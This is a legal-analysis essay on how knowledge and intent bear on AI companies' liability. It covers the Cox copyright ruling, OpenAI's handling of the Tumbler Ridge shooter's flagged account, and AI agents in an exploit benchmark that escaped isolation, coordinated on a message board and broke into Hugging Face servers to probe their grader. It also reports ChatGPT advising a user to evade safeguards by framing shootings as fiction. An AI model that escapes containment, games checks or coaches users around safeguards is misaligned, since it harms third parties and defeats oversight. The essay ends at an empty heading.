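Robby Starbuck's case against Google depends largely on what he had told the company. The record labels that sued Cox Communications, an American internet provider, had much more evidence that they had warned the company. In 2013 and 2014 they sent Cox at least 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to share music illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. The Court held that Cox had not intended its customers to infringe, even though it knew that some of them were doing so.

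### Sellers of recorders and file-sharing software

Cox hadn't copied any songs itself, so the labels relied on secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's wrong. The Copyright Act doesn't set out rules for this, and judges developed two kinds. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, such as the owner of a music venue. It doesn't require knowledge of the infringement. Contributory infringement applies to someone who helps or encourages the infringer. It depends on the helper's state of mind, and judges have disagreed about which state of mind is enough.

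The Supreme Court first dealt with the question in 1911, in a case about an unauthorized film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The maker had sold the film to distributors and advertised it for public showings, which infringed the novel's copyright. The Court held the maker liable because it had invited the infringement. It contrasted the maker with a liquor seller who merely knows that a buyer is contemplating something unlawful.

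In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some buyers used it to copy television programs without permission. Sony couldn't know which buyers would do this. The Court ruled 5–4 that selling a copying device isn't contributory infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax had two such uses. Some broadcasters, including the children's television host Fred Rogers, were happy for people to record their programs. The Court also considered recording a program to watch it later a fair use, even without the owner's consent.

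Meanwhile, the lower courts used a broader formula from a 1971 decision, which made a person liable if they knew of the infringement and induced, caused or "materially contributed" to it. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* traces how judges adapted this formula to the internet. By 2007, one appeals court was holding the operator of a computer system liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on the system and didn't take "simple measures" that it could have taken to prevent further damage.

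*Grokster* (2005) was about software that let users swap files directly with each other. Its distributors argued that *Sony* protected them because people could also swap files lawfully. The Supreme Court disagreed because there was separate evidence that the distributors wanted people to infringe. They had courted former users of Napster, a song-sharing service that the courts had effectively shut down. They also hadn't tried to filter out infringing files, and they earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court said that neither failing to filter nor knowing that users infringed would have been enough by itself.

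### What Cox knew and did

The labels hired a company to find people sharing their songs over BitTorrent, a system for exchanging files. The company could identify the internet address of the connection but not the person using it. Cox could match an address to a subscriber's account, and it had a thirteen-step policy that began with polite warnings and ended in termination. According to Ochoa, Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in two years, or about one for every 5,100 notices. It cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

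The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives internet companies a "safe harbor" from copyright damages if, among other things, they reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Cox had lost this protection in an earlier case, so it had to defend itself under the ordinary rules, though the loss didn't in itself make it liable. In 2019 the jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

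An appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement because there was evidence that Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular accounts, expected it to continue and kept the accounts open to avoid losing revenue. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

### Two ways to show intent

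Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement." A copyright owner can show this in two ways:

1. the provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as the distributors in *Grokster* had;
2. the provider sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

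Cox had done neither. It hadn't promoted piracy, and its warnings and suspensions had discouraged it at least a little. Most people use internet access lawfully. The notices proved that Cox knew about the infringement, but Thomas held that knowledge was not enough, even if Cox had done little in response.

This is an unusual meaning of "intent". In tort law, someone who is substantially certain of a result is treated as intending it, and the appeals court thought the jury had evidence that Cox believed some accounts would infringe again. Under Thomas's rule that belief doesn't matter. Read literally, the rule would protect a provider whose chief executive privately hoped for more piracy, as long as nobody at the company encouraged it. A company could also be liable for selling a service with no real lawful use, even without direct evidence of what its managers wanted. The rule therefore depends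 more on what a company did than on what anyone there was thinking. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, support the result but say that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas had limited secondary liability too much. In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had not ruled out other theories from judge-made law, especially aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone commit a wrong. She would have let courts infer intent to help from what the helper knew, using the tort definition of intent.

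She reasoned that Cox won even under that approach because it didn't know who was infringing. After three notices about one home, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use that connection to infringe again. But the infringer could be anyone in the household, or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox would know even less about who was infringing on a connection that served a university or a hospital.

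Her reasoning explains why it would be harsh to disconnect the household, but it is less convincing about intent. If Cox was substantially certain that a connection would carry more stolen music, it is hard to see why Cox also had to know which person would do the copying. An AI company would find it harder to avoid liability under her test, because it normally has records of the customer's account, the request and the answer. If one customer asked a chatbot for copyrighted novels every day, and staff had read the requests, the company couldn't claim not to know who was asking.

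Sotomayor also objected that Thomas's rule makes the safe harbor almost pointless, since internet providers have little reason to meet its conditions if they aren't liable anyway. Thomas replied that the statute only creates defenses and doesn't make anyone liable. Cotropia and Gibson add that Congress wanted to protect companies while judges worked out the ordinary rules, so it doesn't matter if those rules turn out more generous than the safe harbor. That answers the legal point but doesn't address her practical concern that providers will stop trying to discourage infringement.

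### Where knowledge still counts

Other areas of law give knowledge more weight. Suppose a company receives accurate notices about what one customer is doing and ignores them.

| Area of law | State of mind required | Effect of ignoring the notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright, after *Cox* | Intent, shown by encouragement or a service tailored to infringement | Not enough |
| Inducing patent infringement | Knowledge that the acts infringe a patent, as well as active encouragement | Proves knowledge but not encouragement |
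| Trademark | Knowledge, or reason to know, that the customer is infringing | Probably liable if it keeps supplying the customer |
| Trade secrets | Knowledge, or reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly | Probably liable if it uses or discloses the secret itself |
| Aiding and abetting, under *Twitter v. Taamneh* | Conscious and culpable participation in the wrong | Usually not enough |

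Thomas said his two routes track patent law. But patent law also requires knowledge, although knowledge alone is not enough for liability. Someone who encourages infringing acts must know that the acts infringe, or be willfully blind to it, as the fryer manufacturer was in *Global-Tech*.

The trademark rule comes from a 1982 Supreme Court decision, and Ochoa points out that it is nearly identical to the copyright rule the Court rejected in *Cox*. He expects trademark defendants to argue that the trademark rule should be rejected too. He also thinks "reason to know" sounds like negligence, though it is somewhat narrower because it carries no duty to investigate. The trade secret rule covers a company's own use of the information, so it is easier to justify holding the company liable once it learns where the information came from.

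*Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under an antiterrorism statute that covers anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies knew the group recruited on their platforms and didn't do enough to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and the family hadn't linked the platforms closely enough to the attack. The Court considered knowledge and assistance together, so a company that gives more direct help may be liable on weaker proof of knowledge.

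*Cox* is a copyright decision, although Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine companies citing it in disputes over "errant AI actors". So if a chatbot helps a customer write letters to defraud pensioners, the victims would probably have to rely on something like *Taamneh*. Their claim would be stronger in one way than the family's in *Taamneh*, because writing a letter for a particular fraud is more direct help than hosting an account. They would still have to show that someone at the company knew about the fraud, unless a court was willing to attribute the model's information to the company.

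### Claims against AI companies since Cox

In April 2025, before *Cox*, Judge Sidney Stein let newspapers go ahead with their claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied partly on more than 100 pages of examples from the *New York Times* and on "widely publicized" infringement by users. In December he allowed a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis under a standard that accepted constructive knowledge.

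OpenAI argued in June 2026 that *Cox* had eliminated this theory (Clough, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*, 2026). The publishers gave it up. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World published the resulting orders on August 7 and quotes them in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Judge Stein dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, and barred the newspapers from bringing them again. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory claims against Microsoft, because they hadn't shown good cause for amending their complaints. Ziff Davis lost its active claim too, but it could still revive the claims Stein had put on hold, which concerned several newer models, including GPT-5.

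These orders are weaker support for AI companies than they look. The publishers had already agreed to drop the claims against OpenAI, so Stein didn't have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. The publishers' decision to drop the claims does suggest that their lawyers expected to lose.

Authors suing NVIDIA did better. They allege that it gave customers scripts that automatically downloaded the Pile, a collection of training data with about 196,640 books, many of them pirated. NVIDIA compared its AI development software to Cox's internet service, since both have many lawful uses. But in May 2026 a California judge considered the scripts separately from the rest of the software, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). The authors alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement, so they could argue that NVIDIA had supplied something tailored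 to it. They could also argue inducement, because supplying code to download the books might count as encouragement even without advertising.

Much now depends on how narrowly a court defines the service. Almost any general-purpose AI system has substantial lawful uses, but one of its features may not. Even the scripts are a debatable example, because the Pile also contained other material, and NVIDIA says it trained one of the disputed models on that material alone. If customers had good reasons to download the rest of the Pile, the scripts look more like the Betamax, which had substantial lawful uses.

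The Chinese company MiniMax marketed its video generator, Hailuo, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and allegedly advertised it with pictures of superheroes owned by the studios suing it. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that a judge found this enough to allege inducement. Disney and other studios are pursuing a similar claim against the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney asked for judgment under *Cox* in July, and in August the two sides were still disputing whether it had encouraged infringement.

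An early ruling about Twitter, now X, went further. A photographer said he had sent it more than 100 takedown notices and it had done nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* reports that the judge let the claim continue because Cox, by contrast, had at least tried to discourage infringement. The firm concludes that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringement. That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in Thomas's opinion. Ignoring a notice neither encourages infringement nor tailors a service to it. It is evidence of knowledge and inaction, which Thomas said weren't enough.

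All these rulings came early in the cases, when judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so none establishes that NVIDIA, MiniMax or Twitter did what the plaintiffs say.

### When the model makes the copy

Cox carried files that other people had chosen and copied, but a generative model produces the text or image itself, sometimes from material it has memorized. If this means that the developer makes the copy, the developer is a direct infringer, and it is no defense that the developer didn't know about the infringement or intend it.

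Developers reply that the user makes the copy by asking for it. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, told a New York court that any infringing answers resulted from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". A similar "volition" argument might help a baker who unknowingly gets a copyrighted rhyme from a chatbot.

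If a customer brings a book to a copy shop and copies it on a self-service machine, the customer makes the copy, but if a clerk copies it, the shop does. A chatbot resembles the self-service machine because no employee decides what to copy. But the chatbot's user doesn't bring the book, so a model that can reproduce a novel from a short request is more like a shop that keeps the novel behind the counter.

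The details of the request matter too. The studios' complaint against Midjourney includes the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", quoted by Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. The user plainly wanted a picture of the *Star Wars* character, but didn't describe his appearance. In the MiniMax case, the studios say that Hailuo added costumes and backgrounds that weren't in the prompts. That is good evidence that the copied expression came from the model, and the judge also allowed the studios' direct claim to proceed.

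If developers win on volition, copyright owners will have to show under *Cox* that the developer intended the infringement. A developer could win on that point too, leaving the copyright owner with only the user to sue. That is a reasonable result for a user who set out to get a free novel, but a poor one for the baker.

### Should a supplier that knows be excused?

Cotropia and Gibson concede that under *Cox* an internet provider could keep serving a customer who announced a plan to pirate music. They say the same is true of the power company and a shop that sells network cables. If knowledge were enough for liability, each would have to investigate its customers and decide whom to refuse.

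Disconnecting an account can also punish many innocent people. According to Broadband Breakfast, Cox said the accounts that kept getting notices belonged mostly to businesses and institutions such as universities, hotels and military housing, each with hundreds or thousands of users. The notices were accusations, and no court had tested most of them. Ochoa, who preferred Sotomayor's approach, agrees that losing internet access is too severe a penalty for alleged infringement.

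His main criticism is that Thomas applied a rule about products to a service. Sony had no further contact with customers after they bought a Betamax, but Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could stop serving them when it learned what they were doing. Cox did disconnect subscribers who owed it money, although an unpaid bill is much easier to verify than an accusation of piracy.

An AI developer has a stronger reason to act than Cox did, because it can usually do something milder than close an account. It can refuse one request or block one passage and let the customer keep using the model for everything else. These filters make mistakes, but a mistaken refusal harms a customer far less than losing internet access. The older "simple measures" rule would fit AI developers better than *Cox*, since it requires action only when a company knows about specific material and can easily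 do something about it.

Under a knowledge-based rule, a company's lawyers may advise it not to read users' requests, because reading them could make it liable. The willful blindness doctrine prevents only the worst cases, because it applies only to a company that already believes infringement is highly probable. *Cox* removes the risk of liability from reading requests, but it also gives a company little reason to read them or to act on what it finds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could change this by amending the Copyright Act to specify what knowledge makes a supplier liable.

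## Warnings inside a company: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI employees reviewed a ChatGPT account that the company's software had flagged for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but didn't call the police. Eight months later the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims are suing OpenAI for negligence, which doesn't require intent. What the company knew about the danger is central to their case, whereas knowledge alone didn't make Cox liable for its customers' piracy.

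### From the flagged account to the courts

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of events. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then considered whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold, so OpenAI banned the account without referring it. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return.

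On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

In the same letter, dated February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found it today. Its new criteria allow for users who are dangerous but don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that outside experts had started helping to refine the criteria several months earlier, so OpenAI may have loosened them before the shooting. She didn't mention anyone rechecking old cases afterward. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), the minister asked OpenAI in March to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year.

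Victims and their families filed the first seven suits in California in April. Teachers, students and a principal sued on September 2, and British Columbia sued later that month. The province wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and wants the court to order changes in how the company handles threats, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

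### What OpenAI disputes

The main factual dispute is who decided not to call the police, and why. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The September complaints allege that company leaders vetoed this recommendation in order to protect OpenAI's reputation, and they name Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, as the person in charge of the decision (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

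Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. In its suit, the province blames the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other senior executives. Altman apologized in 2026 for the failure to alert the police, but the apology doesn't show that he knew about the account in 2025.

Other allegations concern what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She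 ordered their release on December 8, except those about weapons and explosives.

The conversations won't reveal what OpenAI's staff said to each other. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

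Corley has yet to decide whether the suits can go ahead. OpenAI first argued that they belong in British Columbia. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's rules. In November OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument may help OpenAI against the claims about ChatGPT's answers, but it gives no reason why staff couldn't have called the police.

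### Four points at which a company might know

The statement "OpenAI knew" could refer to the model, a classifier (here, software that sorts messages by apparent risk), an employee or a manager. In the table, the fact in question is that a user poses a serious danger to others.

| What happened | Actual knowledge | Reason to know | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model processed the words | No, unless a court attributes the model's information to the company | Probably not, because no person has seen anything | Possible, if a careful company would have checked for such messages |
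| A classifier flagged them | Probably not, because most flagged users may be harmless | Arguable, and stronger if flags are usually right | Likely, if nobody looked at a serious flag |
| An employee read them | Of the words, yes; of the danger, only if the employee recognized it | Yes, if a reasonable reader would have inferred the danger | Likely, if the employee carelessly dismissed them or told nobody |
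| A manager decided not to report them | Of the reviewers' warning, if they gave one; of the danger, only if the manager believed them | Stronger, because the warning is a further fact pointing to danger | Depends on whether the decision was reasonable |

The last column also assumes that the company owes a duty of care to the people at risk, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI admits that its classifier detected Van Rootselaar's account, that people reviewed it and that the company made a decision. So it can't use the argument that helped it against Mark Walters, that nobody at the company had seen the text. But the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI knew she was planning the attack goes further than the evidence made public so far. An employee can believe that someone is a credible threat without knowing that she will attack a school eight months later. That belief, followed by a decision to do nothing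 more, would fit recklessness better than knowledge.

A negligence claim doesn't require either. The plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have called the police or caught the second account. They would also have to show that doing so would probably have prevented the deaths. British Columbia asserts this but hasn't yet had to prove it.

Who made the decision matters more for punitive damages. In California, a company generally owes these only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in or approved sufficiently blameworthy conduct, such as consciously disregarding other people's safety. A junior investigator's bad judgment wouldn't normally be enough.

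### The Florida State University suit

On April 17, 2025, two months before OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The suspect is Phoenix Ikner, a student there. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on when and where he would find the most potential victims and which gun and ammunition to use, according to Fortune (2026). The authorities also say ChatGPT told him an attack could get more media attention if it involved children, PBS reports.

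Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She said "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. It says it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

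Joshi's statement is about general knowledge, which doesn't include knowledge of a particular user such as Ikner. Public accounts of the case describe what the model processed and wrote, but don't establish that any employee read it before the attack. If nobody did, OpenAI's denial is plausible as a statement about its staff. The company may still have been negligent in releasing a chatbot that gave those answers. The free-speech defense matters more here because the claim is largely about what ChatGPT wrote. Joshi has filed a reply to that defense, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss has been reported.

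The State of Florida is suing OpenAI separately under consumer-protection law. In September, a federal judge sent that case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling settles only where the case will be heard.

### The duty to warn

Knowing about a danger doesn't by itself create a duty to act. American courts generally don't hold people liable for failing to protect strangers from someone else's violence. One exception comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

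Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in 1969. The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the potential victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to someone. The duty doesn't depend on actual knowledge. California's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

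Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good answer to a claim under the therapists' rule, but courts could still recognize a new duty for similar reasons.

A bigger problem is that Stacey's comparison combines two different relationships. ChatGPT had the long, confiding conversations that might resemble therapy, while the employees who could have called the police only read a stranger's messages. If the duty rests on the first relationship, the court has to decide what a chatbot "should have determined", or attribute the chatbot's information to the company. It would be simpler to base the duty on what the employees saw and did. The plaintiffs could then argue that a company that investigates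 threats and reserves the power to report them should do so with reasonable care.

Giansante (2026) points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that statutes require banks to report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals to report some dangerous patients. No comparable law specifies when AI companies must call the police, so they choose their own thresholds. Giansante argues that this favors inaction, since a company faces no penalty for setting its threshold too high.

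### Adding up what employees know

The best-known American ruling on collective knowledge, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), also concerned a bank's reporting duty. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals but didn't, and a jury convicted it of 31 offenses.

The trial judge had told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew on the job. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies split tasks among many people and shouldn't escape liability because the relevant knowledge was split too. The jury also had to find that the bank had acted willfully, and the court accepted the bank's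 indifference to the reporting rules as evidence of willfulness.

Critics object that combining the knowledge of several innocent people doesn't produce a guilty mind. A teller may know about the checks and a compliance officer may know the rule, without either having reason to suspect a violation. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. It thought doing so would turn the knowledge requirement into a loose form of constructive knowledge. Others read the 1987 ruling narrowly, because there was evidence in that case that individual employees had known enough.

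Some American courts accept versions of the doctrine, whereas courts in Canada and Britain look for a "directing mind", a senior person or body whose wrong counts as the company's own (Petrin, 2026, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*). They can also hold a company vicariously liable for the wrongs of junior employees, so OpenAI could still be liable for a careless reviewer if the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to Canada.

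The plaintiffs hardly need collective knowledge for the June 2025 decision if, as they allege, the same employees read the messages, saw the danger and recommended a call. Collective knowledge would be more useful for the second account. Suppose one employee remembered the ban, another knew that the system for catching returning users often failed, and a third had noticed disturbing messages on the new account. Together, they would have known all the essential facts. But if no employee had seen the new messages, one of those facts would be missing, because the rule in *Bank of New England* combines what people know and doesn't count text that only a machine has processed.

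### Measuring what a company could find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to count some of that text as company knowledge. The idea comes from philosophers who argue that a notebook or phone can be part of a person's mind if the person uses it the way others use memory. Perrier applies this to companies and treats knowledge as an ability to retrieve reliable information quickly.

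Each method of finding something out gets a score, calculated by multiplying a speed factor by a reliability factor. The speed factor is 1/(1 + t/T), where t is the expected search time and T is a chosen reference time. The reliability factor is the probability that finding the information, summarizing it and checking the result are all done correctly. The company's score is the highest score among its available methods, and the company "knows" the fact if that score reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes or the legal standard.

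Suppose a court asks whether a company knew that a banned user had returned. The reference time is an hour and the threshold is 0.7.

- An investigator would need 30 minutes and would be right 90 percent of the time. The speed factor is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, and the score is 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.60.
- An AI search would take one minute, for a speed factor of 0.98. It finds the right records 95 percent of the time, and the summary and the check are each right 90 percent of the time, so its reliability is 0.77. The score is 0.98 × 0.77, or about 0.76.

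The company therefore knew, even if nobody ran the search.

How easily a company could have found a fact helps show whether it *should* have known it. As Perrier argues, a board has a weaker excuse for missing a fact it could have found in milliseconds than one that would have taken archivists months. But ease of search is a poor measure of actual knowledge, which the Supreme Court in *Sulyma* distinguished from having information close at hand. Perrier also suggests that skipping a quick search could support a finding of willful blindness. Under *Global-Tech*, it could do so only if someone already believed that the fact was very probably true.

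The formula has other problems. In the example, the investigator is more accurate than the AI search but gets a lower score. An instant coin toss would score 0.5, the same as a perfect answer that took an hour. "Error" also needs a careful definition when the danger is rare, because software that declared every user harmless would almost never be wrong but would miss every killer.

### Should a flag count as knowledge?

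Treating every flag as knowledge would be a mistake, mainly because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless users would still flag about 50,000 harmless people, or more than 500 for every attacker it catches. If the company had to report every flag, it would overwhelm the police with false alarms, and officers would visit some harmless users.

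Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same rules would presumably extend to emails and text messages. Reviewing chats already carries legal risk. Law360 reports in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* that two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" reviewed millions of conversations.

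If a flag proved knowledge, companies would also have a reason to switch off the classifier, just as a knowledge-based copyright rule would discourage them from reading users' requests. Perrier's metric similarly discourages better search tools, since they can only raise a company's score. A negligence standard reduces the problem because failing to monitor can itself be careless, but only if courts recognize a duty to monitor.

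These objections are much weaker once a person has read the messages. In the example, a company could have people review the 50,000 flags and send the police only the few that looked serious. The company would then have to review each flag and respond reasonably to a reviewer's warning, though not always by calling the police. Geist thinks the law should judge OpenAI by its process and by whether it followed that process, and wants companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make. But following a published standard shouldn't be a complete defense, because the company may have set the standard carelessly. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's process worked up to and including the reviewers' recommendation to call the police, and the company would have to explain why it overruled them.

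## AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, as they had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but this time the company's own software did the harm. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, and the company didn't realize they had done so until more than a week after the attack began. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed intrusions by their models. The main American hacking law covers people and companies that intentionally get into computers without permission, and it isn't clear that anyone did.

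### What the agents did

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. It ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks reached the internet and left messages for each other on an improvised message board.

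Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

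According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. OpenAI realized this on July 20 and announced it the next day.

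The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found that its models had broken into three organizations' computers. Two of the organizations hadn't noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that some of the prompts had told the models that everything around them was simulated. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta said a similar error had let a model reach the internet and hack another company, and that Google made a comparable disclosure.

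### Getting in and causing damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) contains several offenses, with different mental states for the intrusion and for the harm that follows.

| Offense | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining information | Intentionally gets in without authorization | No damage required |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sends it | Intends the damage |
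| Causing damage recklessly | Intentionally gets in without authorization | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentionally gets in without authorization | None required |

"Knowingly" means here that the person is aware of sending the code. "Intentionally" is stricter. In 1986, Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in the offense of obtaining information, because it didn't want to punish people who stumbled into someone else's files. A Senate committee explained that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective", which is close to purpose in the *Model Penal Code*. A person who is practically certain that an intrusion will happen may therefore not meet this standard, even though that certainty would count as intent in tort.

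The Justice Department also requires its prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of access, the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). A hacker who knows that a password was stolen can meet this standard without ever having heard of the CFAA. According to OpenAI, nobody at the company knew the relevant facts until a week after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. The case would be very different if an engineer had seen on July 12 that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers and had let them continue. The majority in *Quoine* made a similar point about traders who notice a fault and leave the software running.

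The best-known case about a program that got out of control is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to expose weak security and had tried to limit the copying, but the program spread far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause this harm. The court held that they only had to prove he meant to get into the computers without authorization. (Congress later rewrote the provision, which is why the table has separate offenses for intended, reckless and other damage.)

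Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think *Morris* supports a case against AI developers because the program spread "without further direction from its creator." They also suggest that OpenAI may have been reckless to run a model trained to exploit software, with safeguards off and a link to the outside. Both arguments help only with the damage element, and the offense of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, so he intended the access even though he didn't choose each machine. OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, and recklessness about whether they would get out isn't an intention to enter Hugging Face.

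### What the agents wrote

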